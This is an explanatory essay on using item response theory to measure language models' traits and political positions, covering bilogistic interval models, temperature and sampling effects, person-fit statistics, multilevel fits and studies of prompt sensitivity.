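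Each item has an interval of acceptable positions, from b_l to b_u. The probability of success is a product of two logistic curves, which is why the model is called bilogistic:

P = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first curve lowers the probability when there is too little of the tendency, and the second lowers it when there is too much. The factor A = 1 / σ(a′r)², where r is half the interval's width, raises the peak to exactly 1. The adjusted slope a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 makes the curves steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at both ends of the interval.

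For an interval from −2 to 2 with a = 1, the probability of success is 1 at θ = 0, 0.90 at θ = 1, 0.54 at θ = 2 and 0.17 at θ = 3. Without the two adjustments, the probability would peak at 0.78. If b_u is infinite, a stronger tendency never lowers the probability of success, and the equation becomes the two-parameter model.

### Intervals from a rubric instead of a population

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues get the intervals from GPT-4.1's judgments rather than estimating them from a table of answers. They wrote a rubric for each propensity that describes seven levels from −3 to 3, with 0 for no bias. They then gave GPT-4.1 the rubric and an item, and had it judge whether an agent at each level would probably choose the unbiased option. In one item, a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2 percent chance of $515. GPT-4.1 gave this item the interval from −1 to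 3, so only an agent with a strong taste for risk is expected to pass up the guaranteed $500.

With the intervals fixed, θ is the only unknown, so a single language model's answers are enough to estimate it. Adding language models to the study does not change the scale. This is a large gain because the field has only tens of distinct respondents, while item response models require hundreds.

The drawback is that errors in the annotations carry over directly into θ. If GPT-4.1 set every bound one level too high, every estimated position would also be one level too high, and the fit and standard errors would not change. Rounding to whole levels also biases extreme estimates toward zero. The equation puts the 50 percent point at the bound, but the annotator records the last level that still succeeds, so the real 50 percent point is up to one level further out.

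Annotation is harder to justify for political values, because someone has to decide which answer counts as unbiased. Researchers could avoid this by annotating the range of positions at which a respondent would agree with a statement, which gives an unfolding model with known locations. If they have a reasonable number of respondents, they could use the annotations as priors and correct them using the answers.

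### What the experiments found

Twelve language models answered 1,412 multiple-choice items on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. Each model answered under system prompts (standing instructions) to show the tendency at one of the seven levels, and also without such a prompt. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the instructed level correlated with the estimated position at 0.9 or higher. As with planted personas, this shows that the method can recover a tendency the prompt supplies.

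The evidence on default tendencies is weaker. For risk aversion, the intervals barely helped predict which items an unprompted model would get wrong. The pseudo-R², which compares the fit with that of a constant success rate, was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models. The paper describes OpenAI's o1 as leaning introverted, with an estimate of −0.94, but the standard error is 1.96.

Some fits may also have placed models at the wrong end of the scale. Under the prompt for extreme introversion, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 14B and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B had estimates of 2.74 and 3.16, at the extraverted end. Scoring answers only as right or wrong does not record which way a model erred. Counting how often these two models chose the introverted and the extraverted option would show whether they gave extraverted answers or the fits misplaced them.

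Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a language model would correctly answer questions from six existing benchmarks. The basic version used 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires. Adding the propensity intervals raised the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the training. On new questions from the benchmarks used in training, the gain was 0.0015, which could be due to chance. The classifiers used the annotated intervals but not the bilogistic curve, so the gain supports the annotations more than the curve.

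### A battery of 28 propensities

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities, including ten values such as benevolence and security. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 items, each for an intended interval, and GPT-5.1 assigned each item an interval without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5 percent of items, and both ends were within one level of the intended ends for 83.2 percent.

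The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because the battery uses six intended intervals equally often and an annotator who answered "−2 to 2" every time would be within one level on 67 percent of the items. GPT-5.1 scored lower than that on two values, benevolence (64.4 percent) and universalism (54.4 percent). Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals have no ground truth, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any language model's position.

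Every intended interval starts at −3 or ends at 3, so each item is meant to detect bias in only one direction. A two-parameter curve would describe such items about as well as the bilogistic one. It would also avoid a small error. With 3 as the upper bound, the bilogistic curve gives an agent at θ = 3 about a 50% chance of success, although the annotator judged that such an agent would succeed. An infinite bound would be more accurate.

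### Choosing the shape from the data

The simplest check is to plot, for each item, the share of agreeing answers against respondents' positions estimated from the other items. A steady rise supports the two-parameter model, and a hump supports an unfolding model. The positions should come from items with an obvious direction, since a scale built mostly from moderate statements may itself be wrong, as it was in the immigration survey.

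This plot is more informative for language models than for people because each model can be sampled repeatedly. With 25 answers per item, each in a fresh context, a model's share of agreement is precise enough for even thirty models to reveal a hump. But seeing the hump requires respondents on both sides of the statement. All the language models in the voter comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues scored on the liberal side, so their answers might show only one slope. A two-parameter curve would then fit those models adequately but could fail badly for conservative personas.

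The analyst can also fit both models to part of the table and compare the probabilities they give to the answers left out. Suppose a respondent at θ = 2 disagrees with the moderate statement from the five-position example. The unfolding model gave this answer a probability of 0.90, and a flat two-parameter curve gave it 0.57. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −0.57. The model whose logarithms have the higher total over all the left-out answers predicts better. When a language model has answered an item many times, all of those answers have to be left out together, or near-copies of the test answers will remain in the data used for fitting. With few language models, the analyst can also list the difference between the two totals for each one, because one or two radical personas could account for the unfolding model's whole advantage.

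## What does a trait position mean when the answers are sampled?

Researchers can almost never observe the probabilities that an item response curve gives for people, because each person answers each item once. A language model can answer the same item hundreds of times, so researchers can check what the probability refers to and whether the fitted value is right.

### Two readings of one probability

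*On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes two readings of P, the probability of a given answer. In the "stochastic subject" reading, P is the chance that a particular individual would give the answer if asked again. In the random sampling reading, P is the share of individuals at that trait position who give it.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the difference with a man called John, whose intelligence gives him a 0.70 probability of solving an easy sum. On the first reading, John would solve it in about 70 of 100 attempts. On the second, which matches Birnbaum's definition, 0.70 is the share of people at John's level who always solve it, and no individual's answer depends on chance. The two readings predict the same data if each person answers once.

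The first reading needs an account of what repetition would mean. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook on test theory uses a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again. Brown is unsure how he feels, so his answers vary. The distribution of his answers over many repetitions is his propensity distribution, and the share of favorable answers is his probability of answering favorably. In *Functional Thought Experiments*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) explain that the brainwashing is necessary because a probability defined as a long-run frequency requires independent trials, and a real Mr. Brown would remember the question, get tired or learn from the procedure.

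The two readings give the same number if everybody at a given position has the same probability of agreeing. Psychometricians call this assumption local homogeneity. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that it does not follow from the other assumptions of an item response model. Borsboom and colleagues added in 2003 that nobody can test it in people, because the test would require asking a person the same question many times and brainwashing them in between to forget their earlier answers.

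### Checking a language model against the curve

Starting a fresh context is a practical version of the brainwashing. The model's weights stay the same and nothing from the earlier exchange remains, as long as the provider has not updated the model and no memory feature carries text over. The individual in this experiment is the model together with its prompt and temperature, since changing the prompt or the temperature can change the probabilities.

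To test the first reading, the analyst has to estimate the item parameters from other language models, because some set of difficulties will always reproduce one model's probabilities exactly. The analyst then estimates the tested model's position from half of the items and uses the fitted curves to predict its probability of agreeing with each of the remaining items. Suppose the prediction for one item is 0.70 and the model agrees in 95 of 100 fresh contexts. If 0.70 were right, the standard error of the observed share would be 0.046, so the observed share is more than five standard errors above the prediction. (A full test would also allow for error in θ and in the item parameters.)

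With many models, the analyst can measure how far the data lie between the two readings. Let p be a model's own probability of agreeing with an item, estimated from many samples, and P the value on the curve at its position. The measure is

average of (p − P)² / (P(1 − P))

The measure is 0 if every model is on the curve, and 1 if each model always gives the same answer, so that P is only the share of models that agree. Contreras's data, with 30 fresh answers per item from each of 25 models, would suit this calculation once the noise from having only 30 answers is subtracted.

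A value near 1 would make P harder to interpret for language models than for people. Researchers can survey a random sample of an electorate, so "the share of voters at this position" has a clear meaning. But the language models in a table are usually the ones the researchers could access, and several may come from one company. Adding four more models from that company could change the share even though we had learned nothing new about any other model.

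### Equal positions, different answers

Even when the fitted position is right, models with the same position can behave very differently. Suppose there are 20 items with a = 1 and b = 0. Model C agrees with each item half the time, while Model D always agrees with ten of them and never with the other ten. Both have an expected total of 10, so both have a position of 0 in the one-parameter model.

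| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agreements | 10 | 10 |
| Position | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the total between runs | 2.24 | 0 |
| Share of answers repeated in a second run | 50% | 100% |

C may give opposite answers if asked about rent control twice. D might support every economic proposal in the questionnaire, oppose every proposal on immigration, and give the same answers on every run. A single run would not reliably distinguish the two models unless the analyst already knew which ten items D agrees with, but a second run would.

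*Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty* (van der Linden, 1979) analyzes respondents like D, whose answer to each item never changes, and compares drawing their items from a large pool to drawing red and white marbles from a vase. If D agrees with half of the items in a large pool, its total on 20 randomly drawn items has a standard deviation of 2.24, the same as C's. The standard error of θ, which is 0.45 for both models, is therefore reasonable for predicting D's answers to other items from the pool, but far too large for predicting its answers if the same 20 items are asked again.

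### Temperature changes the slope

A model's position between C's wavering and D's certainty depends partly on the temperature. Suppose that the model has to answer immediately with one of two tokens. It computes a score for each, z₁ for "agree" and z₀ for "disagree", and the software divides both scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

P = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₀/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀)/T))

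If the two-parameter model holds at T = 1, the difference z₁ − z₀ equals a(θ − b). At any other temperature,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a/T)(θ − b)))

Temperature therefore changes the slope but not the position or the difficulty. With a(θ − b) = 1, the formula gives the earlier figures of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. A model whose position equals an item's difficulty agrees half the time at any temperature above zero.

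The same result holds for the generalized partial credit model, where sampling at temperature T divides the discrimination by T and leaves the thresholds unchanged. In the graded response model, changing the temperature generally produces option probabilities that no longer fit the model's formula. This is a reason to prefer the partial credit model when the answers are directly sampled ratings.

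Two models at the same temperature setting can still differ in how concentrated their answer probabilities are, for example because one company's training concentrated them more. Each model then has its own effective temperature. An item response model that ignores this will estimate positions that are too extreme for models with more concentrated answers. Suppose a model's true position is 0.5 and its effective temperature is 0.5, but the analyst assumes T = 1 for every model and a = 1 for every item.

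| Item difficulties | Estimated position (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|
| All at 0 | 1.00 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.72 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.58 |

Giving each model its own slope, a/T, with T fixed at 1 for one reference model, solves this problem only if the items differ in difficulty, b. When every b is 0, the answers depend on θ and T only through the ratio θ/T. A model with a moderate θ and a low T can then have the same answer probabilities as one with an extreme θ and a high T, so sampling more answers can't distinguish them.

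At temperature zero, the slope becomes infinite. If a single trait accounted for all the scores, every language model would agree with each item below its position and reject each item above it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, by Aldahoul and colleagues, used this setting, and the median agreement between repeated outputs (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was above 0.95. Because the language models' answers are nearly fixed, a probability of 0.7 from one of the study's fitted curves can only be the share of respondents at that position who agree, not the chance that a given language model would agree if asked again.

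### Why reasoning models are different

The derivation assumes that temperature acts only on the answer token. But a reasoning model writes a passage before it answers, and temperature changes which passage it writes. Suppose the first word of the passage determines which of three lines of argument the model follows. One has probability 0.4 and ends in disagreement, and the other two have probability 0.3 each and end in agreement.

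| Temperature | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature favors the most common single argument, even though most of the arguments lead to the other answer. A change of slope cannot reproduce the resulting drop from 0.60 to 0.39, because dividing a(θ − b) by a positive number never moves the probability across 0.5. In an item response model, the drop would look like a change in position or difficulty. Researchers who compare reasoning models at different temperatures therefore have to measure the effect of temperature instead of correcting for it with a formula.

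### The standard error as a measure of inconsistency

Aldahoul and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model's moderate average reflects moderate views or a mixture of strong, opposing ones. As one measure of inconsistency, they used 1/SE, where SE is the standard error of a respondent's estimated position in the two-parameter fit to 46 survey items. 1/SE was about 4.5 for strong partisans, 5.4 for weak partisans and 5.6 for the median voter.

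In the two-parameter model, however, the standard error depends on the respondent's answers only through θ. Apart from a small contribution from the prior, 1/SE is the square root of the questionnaire's information, so it is largest where many items have difficulties close to θ. The median voter's 5.6 corresponds to a standard error of 0.18 and the strong partisans' 4.5 to one of 0.22, so the survey estimates the median voter's position more precisely. The paper attributes the order of the groups to the items being densest in the middle of the scale, but still interprets the values as inconsistency.

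Doubling the number of items in the questionnaire raises the measure, 1/SE, by about 41 percent for everybody, although nobody has become less consistent. If the fit treats refusals as missing, a language model at the median voter's position that declines half the items would have a value of about 4.0 and appear more consistent than a strong partisan. The paper also says the models with the lowest values are well located, but a low 1/SE means a large standard error.

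Its other measure, the variance of answers coded +1 and −1, equals 1 − m², where m is their average, so it too depends only on the overall balance of answers. A firm moderate would support the milder half of a set of liberal proposals and reject the more radical half, yet these answers have the maximum variance of 1. The positions on separate issues, such as Mistral Large's, are much better evidence of mixed views.

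### Person fit

Psychometricians have statistics designed to show whether a respondent's answers suit the scale. They compare the answers with what the fitted curves predict at the respondent's position. One common version starts from L, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the respondent's whole set of answers:

l_z = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L)

The expected value and standard deviation are those for a respondent at the same θ who follows the model. A clearly negative value means the answers are less probable than expected from such a respondent.

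Take ten statements with a = 1 and difficulties of −2.5, −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Three respondents each agree with five of them.

| Statements the respondent agrees with | θ | Standard error | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five mildest | 0 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| Five picked by tossing coins | 0 | 0.81 | −3.0 on average |
| The five most demanding | 0 | 0.81 | −7.5 |

The standard error is the same in all three rows. Only the person-fit statistic shows that the last respondent accepts the radical statements while rejecting the mild ones, so a position of 0 describes that respondent badly. For long questionnaires, analysts often treat person-fit values below about −2 as suspicious. With few items, or when θ is estimated from the same answers, it is safer to simulate respondents who follow the model and see what values they produce.

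A language model can fit the scale poorly and still answer consistently between runs. If it accepts only the five most demanding statements in every run, its answers are perfectly stable but follow a different order from the one the scale assumes. Repeating the questionnaire distinguishes this model from one that answers at random, which will pick a different five next time.

*The Person Response Curve* (Trabin and Weiss, 1979) uses a curve for a single respondent to examine how well individuals fit an item response model. For value items, the curve would show how often the respondent agrees as the statements become more demanding. A person usually answers each item once, so the analyst has to group answers to several items to get a rough curve. With 100 sampled answers per item from a language model, each point has a standard error of at most 0.05, and the analyst can see which statements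 depart from the expected decline. If the one-parameter model holds, the analyst can also estimate the language model's effective temperature from the steepness of the curve.

### Fifty models and forty-five questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, by Plisiecki and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on what positions have in common across questionnaires. They gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and well-being, sending each item in a separate request at temperature 1.

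Three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The models repeated their answer in 70.5 percent of 139 pairs, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.550. For a two-option item, this repetition rate would result if every model gave its favored answer with probability 0.82, or if some models never changed their answer and others changed it often. The three items come from two anxiety questionnaires with four answer options. Many models may deny any symptoms on these questionnaires, so the repetition rate could be quite different for political or moral statements.

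The models' averages over the 35 statements shared between questionnaires were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.915. Such a correlation is possible even when single answers are very noisy. If the three repeated items are typical, noise makes up 45 percent of the variance of one answer. If the variance of one answer is set to 1, noise adds only 0.45/35, or 0.013, to the variance of an average of 35. A variance of 0.14 from stable differences between the models' averages would then be enough to produce a correlation of 0.915. Those differences need not reflect a trait. The paper mentions no recoding of reverse-worded items for this comparison, so a general tendency to choose high numbers could account for part of the correlation.

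Plisiecki and colleagues looked for a structure shared by all the questionnaires. They first reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, weighting the items so that the score followed the questionnaire's first statistical dimension instead of using the published scoring key. They then applied principal component analysis to the table of 50 models and 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance and the second 12.0 percent. The first component's correlation with 32 of the 45 scores was above 0.5 in absolute value.

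The 47.1 percent refers to the questionnaire scores, not to the answers themselves. For example, the score on the 100-item HEXACO personality inventory captures 28.9 percent of the variance in the models' answers and correlates at 0.929 with the shared component. Through this score, the component therefore seems to account for about a quarter of the variance in the answers (0.929² × 28.9 percent). That is still a lot for a dimension that correlates almost equally with questionnaires on empathy (0.946) and on difficulties in regulating emotions (0.930).

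Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as a readiness to endorse statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences. When they told the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61 percent, so many of the original differences may have concerned whether a model would claim human experiences as its own. Three psychology students rated 300 of the items, of which 289 were usable. Items rated higher for inner-life content correlated more positively with the component, while items rated higher for social desirability, meaning how favorably agreement portrays the respondent, correlated more negatively. The association with social desirability was the stronger of the two (−0.41 against 0.23 in standardized units). Six rated properties together explained 22.1 percent of the variation between items.

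The way answers were coded may explain one oddity in the results. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations, including "How I dress is important to me", come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire on motivation. On the published form of these scales, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, models high on the component tend to agree that how they dress is important to them, which fits the interpretation better than the negative correlations suggest.

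Models from the same company can differ greatly on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations. It would be a mistake to read a gap like this on one of the underlying questionnaires as a difference in, say, empathy. The component has not been shown to cause the answers either. Borsboom (2006), discussing the Big Five personality traits, points out that a principal component depends on its indicators in much the same way as a total score depends on its items. The component summarizes the 45 scores, and we would need a further argument to show that some tendency in the models produced them.

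### Is there anything behind the position?

Aldahoul and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining ideology as behavior. They say a language model has an ideology if it expresses fairly stable positions that researchers can locate in the spaces used for human politicians and voters. They make no claim about beliefs, and note that political scientists also infer legislators' ideology from votes. They add that language models lack the reasons people have to keep their views coherent, such as party loyalty, reputation and discomfort at contradicting themselves. On this definition, a position summarizes a set of answer probabilities under a given prompt.

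The strength of the behavioral reading is that anyone can check its claims about answer probabilities by sampling. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that such positions matter because they may influence the people who use the models, but their experiment with 1,523 Americans supports this only in part. Models instructed to argue one side of an issue shifted participants' stances toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than uninstructed models did. The uninstructed models, which the researchers had chosen for their measured positions on each issue, had no detectable effect.

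Borsboom and colleagues argue in their 2003 article that item response models require a realist reading, in which the trait exists independently of the questionnaire and explains the answers. If θ were only a summary of the answers, every set of items would define a different variable, and there would be no reason to place a language model that answered items 1 to 20 on the same scale as one that answered items 21 to 40. They also argue that an estimate makes sense only if it can be wrong, which requires a true value. Finally, they contrast the standard model, in which the answers depend on the trait, with one for socioeconomic status, which researchers build out of income, education and neighborhood. There the dependence is reversed, so a rise in salary raises a person's status.

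The argument about error is weaker for language models than for people, because a model's answer probabilities follow from its weights, prompt and settings, whereas Mr. Brown's propensities exist only in a thought experiment. An estimate of θ from one run can therefore differ from the position that unlimited sampling would give, whether or not the model has anything resembling a belief. The argument about different items is harder to answer. A defender of the behavioral reading can treat θ as a prediction about items the model has not yet answered and test it on those items. But if the predictions succeed, a purely behavioral definition does not explain why.

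A good fit does not show that the trait is real. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration by Robert Wood in which coin tosses, treated as answers to test items, fit the one-parameter model perfectly even though no ability produced them. They also note that five continuous traits and six distinct types of people can produce the same correlations between answers. A language model's apparent place on a left–right scale could similarly reflect which of two groups it belongs to, rather than a position on a continuous trait. One group might be models whose developers trained them on similar preference data.

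The realist reading also leaves open what the trait does within a single respondent. According to the 2003 article, differences in a trait can cause differences between people's answers even if the trait causes nothing within any one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a trait causes anything, it must do so within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, responds to this objection and credits it with showing how strong such models' assumptions are.

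It is hard to change a trait in a person and leave everything else alone. Researchers can alter a language model by further training or by changing its internal activity, then give it the same items again. If one internal variable produced all the answers, raising it by Δ would increase the log-odds of agreeing with each item by aΔ, where a is the item's discrimination. An item with a = 2 would therefore shift four times as much as one with a = 0.5. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three chatbots with their base versions, which provides material for a rough version of this check. A leftward shift that was concentrated on a few issues and not proportional to the discriminations would suggest that the training changed several separate opinions at once.

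## How can the model, the prompt and the sampled answer be separated in one fit?

A trait position estimated under one prompt combines a language model's general leaning with that prompt's effect on it. A multilevel item response model gives each part its own term and estimates them together. Educational researchers developed such models for students grouped in schools. Fox and Glas (2001), in *Bayesian Estimation of a Multilevel IRT Model Using Gibbs Sampling*, joined the two-parameter model to a two-level regression. Fox (2007), in *Multilevel IRT Modeling in Practice with the Package mlirt*, applied this approach to the mathematics answers of 3,992 Dutch 15-year-olds in 154 schools and found that about 64 percent of the variance in ability lay between schools. Here, the language model takes the place of the school, and its runs replace the students.

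### Building the model

Each answer still follows the two-parameter curve, but θ now belongs to one run r of language model m under prompt p:

θ_mpr = θ_m + u_mp + v_mpr

Here θ_m is language model m's average position across prompts, u_mp is its shift under prompt p, and v_mpr is the further shift in run r. The fit assumes that each kind of term follows a normal distribution, and it estimates one variance between language models, one between prompts within a language model, and one between runs.

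Suppose a language model has an average position of 0.5. A terse prompt shifts it by −0.8, and one run happens to add 0.2, so θ is −0.1 in that run. On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the chance of agreement is then 0.46. At the model's average position, it would be 0.68.

Glas, Jorgensen and Ten Hove (2025), in *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data*, use the same construction for classroom observations. Four raters scored 34 teachers on six recorded lessons each, and the position behind each set of ratings is the teacher's skill plus shifts for the rater, the lesson and their combinations. To fix the scale, they suggest giving teacher skill a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the same scaling for language models, a prompt variance of 0.5 is half the variance between language models. The free software that Bürkner describes can fit multilevel models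 of this kind.

### Which data identify each term

The fit separates the model, prompt and run variances by comparing pairs of answers to different items. The table uses invented values of 1.0 for the model, 0.5 for the prompt and 0.1 for the run.

| The two answers come from | Terms they share | Covariance of their positions |
|---|---|---|
| the same run | θ_m, u_mp, v_mpr | 1.6 |
| two runs of one model under one prompt | θ_m, u_mp | 1.5 |
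| one model under two prompts | θ_m | 1.0 |
| two models | none | 0 |

The run variance is the difference between the first two rows, and the prompt variance is the difference between the second and third. A study with only one prompt has no data for the third row, so the fit can estimate only the sum of the language-model and prompt variances, 1.5. A program without a prompt term reports all of this as variance between language models. In *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, Brennan (2004) gives the general rule that researchers who want to generalize over a condition but observed only one instance of it will probably overstate reliability and understate error.

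Prompts should also be crossed with language models, so that every language model answers under every prompt. The analyst can then add a term w_p for the shift that prompt p gives to all the language models alike. This shift cancels when the analyst compares language models with each other, but not when the analyst compares one with human voters, so a claim that a language model is left of the average voter has a larger error than a claim that it is left of another language model.

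The run term is useful only when each run keeps the whole questionnaire in one context. With a fresh context for each item, the zero-covariance result applies, so the first two rows of the table are equal and the run variance should be zero. The analyst can then drop the term and record counts, for example that a language model agreed with an item in 7 of 10 draws. In a shared context, the term is only an approximation, because it assumes that a run shifts all its answers equally. If each answer mainly influences the next one, the data violate local independence even with the run term included.

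The variance between language models is the hardest to estimate. Crossing 10 language models with 10 prompts gives 9 independent comparisons between language models, but 81 for how prompts shift individual language models. Even if all the positions were known exactly, an estimated standard deviation of 1 between language models would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 1.8, while an estimate of 0.71 for the prompt shifts would have an interval from 0.61 to 0.84. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examined how evaluation conditions affect measured safety, had only five language models in its analysis and reported a reliability coefficient of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

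### Where item-by-prompt effects enter

A prompt can also change the answer to one item without moving the rest. This effect belongs in the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ_mpr − b − d_imp)))

Here d_imp is the amount by which prompt p raises the difficulty of item i for language model m. Such effects can be large. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 language models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 prompt configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The reliability with which one configuration measures which questions are difficult for a given model ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 across the models. By the standard formula, averaging over all 32 configurations raises the highest reliability from 0.65 to 0.98. These questions had correct answers, so the figures may differ for value items.

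Estimating d_imp requires several answers to the same item under the same prompt. With only one yes-or-no answer per cell, the fit can't distinguish this effect from randomness in sampling the answer, and the effect shows up only as a flatter curve, which means a lower discrimination.

Leaving out d_imp has little effect on estimates of average positions. If d_imp has a variance of 1 and there are 20 equally discriminating items, its average over the items adds only 0.05 (1/20) to the apparent prompt variance. Predictions of single answers under a new prompt suffer much more, because the whole variance of 1 applies to each answer. A language model's answers may also favor one item under every prompt, for example by showing more support for rent control than its other economic answers suggest. This effect needs a separate term for each pairing of model and item, and only adding more items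 can average it out.

### One prompt a hundred times, or ten prompts ten times?

Leaving item noise aside, the error variance of a language model's average position with V prompts and R runs of each is

prompt variance / V + run variance / (V × R)

The table applies this to the invented variances of 0.5 and 0.1. Reliability is the variance between language models, 1.0, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

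| Design | Error variance | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of one prompt | 0.501 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 10 runs of each of 10 prompts | 0.051 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 1 run of each of 100 prompts | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

All three designs use 100 runs. With one prompt, almost all of the error is the shift that prompt causes, and further runs only measure that shift more precisely. Counting only the variation between runs would give a standard error of 0.03 for the first design, less than a twentieth of the true one. If two language models' average positions differ by 1, the first design ranks them in the wrong order about 16 percent of the time and the second about 0.1 percent.

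The third design is the most precise, but it cannot estimate the run variance, and it requires writing and checking 100 prompts. If a new prompt costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per prompt is √(c × run variance / prompt variance). Even for c = 100, this is only √20, or between 4 and 5. For twenty items with a = 1.5, sampling noise in the answers adds roughly 0.09 to the variance of each run, which raises the best number to 6.

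### What generalizability theory does with scores

Calculations like these come from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory divides the variance of scores among the conditions of measurement, called facets, such as raters, tasks and occasions. Researchers can then use the estimated variances to predict the reliability of untried designs.

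Decomposing raw scores can be misleading for yes-or-no answers, because the same shift in position changes some probabilities much more than others. A prompt that adds 1 to the log-odds of agreement raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. In raw scores, the prompt therefore seems to affect the items differently. Graded answers have a similar problem near the ends of the scale, and averaging them also treats every step between options as equal. An item response model puts the shift on the scale of θ, where it is the same for all items, and estimates the thresholds from the answers.

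An item response fit can also use incomplete data, though selective refusals can still bias it. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) set out to compare eight language models but had to drop Claude, Hermes and Llama from the main analysis, because its method required a score in every cell. An item response fit could not have solved every problem with these data, since Claude gave an exchange rate of exactly zero for every scored item in one format.

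Brennan points out that item response models usually treat the items as fixed, so their standard errors describe how much the estimates would vary if the study were repeated with items that have the same parameters. Generalizability theory can treat the items as a sample from a larger set, which makes the standard errors larger. In a multilevel fit with terms for models, prompts and runs, the standard errors also leave out the uncertainty from sampling items unless the analyst models variation between items.

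### How large are prompt effects on questionnaires?

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic measurement in *The Unsampled Truth*. They wrote five versions each of the persona's description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), taking or adapting most of them from published work, and combined them into 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item. They tested 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on five personas, using a 44-item personality inventory and a shorter questionnaire on dark traits. They read the option probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so their results contain no sampling noise.

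The study measured the distance between two prompts as the average number of steps along the five-point scale that probability has to move to turn one answer distribution into the other. On the personality inventory, the distance between two supposedly equivalent prompts averaged 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols had a larger effect than paraphrasing the persona or the item.

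Schwager and colleagues then measured how much of the explained variation came from the four components that should not matter, rather than from the choice of persona. This artifact share exceeded 50 percent for many items, and for some items even in the 14-billion-parameter models. That threshold is lower than it sounds, because the share combines four of the five components and would be 80 percent if all five explained the same amount. The researchers also acknowledge that the personas, which are short biographies about hobbies and habits, may contain little information about the traits in question.

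The published analysis treats each item separately, which is its main gap for a multilevel fit. A distance of one step could come from a prompt that moves all the items in the same direction (a shift u_mp in position) or from one that moves them in different directions (the item effect d_imp). The published shares do not distinguish these two cases, but the same data could.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared prompt effects with differences between language models. Twelve models answered ten questions from an international values survey under 30 system prompts (three tones combined with ten descriptions of the respondent), and ten more times under one prompt with different random seeds. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, the sum of the standard deviations across prompts and across seeds exceeded the standard deviation between models.

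Adding the standard deviations overstates the noise, which the researchers intended because they wanted an upper bound. If both are 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, but independent sources of noise combine to only √(0.36 + 0.36), or 0.85. The ratio also describes a single answer, and averaging over prompts gives a more precise estimate of a model's position. The finding that models differ greatly in their sensitivity to prompts is more robust. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on a map of world cultures, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. A fit that assumes the same prompt variance for all language models would therefore understate the error for Mistral-7B and overstate it for Qwen2.5-3B.

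Hung changed the format of the question as well as its wording. The language models gave their preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, in five formats, with five repetitions of each. Among the five models with complete data, 87.6 percent of the variance in how the models' rankings of the outcomes differed depended on the format. Doubling the repetitions to ten would raise the reliability of a model's ranking only from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the formats to ten would raise it to 0.52.

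### Measurement error in evaluation pipelines

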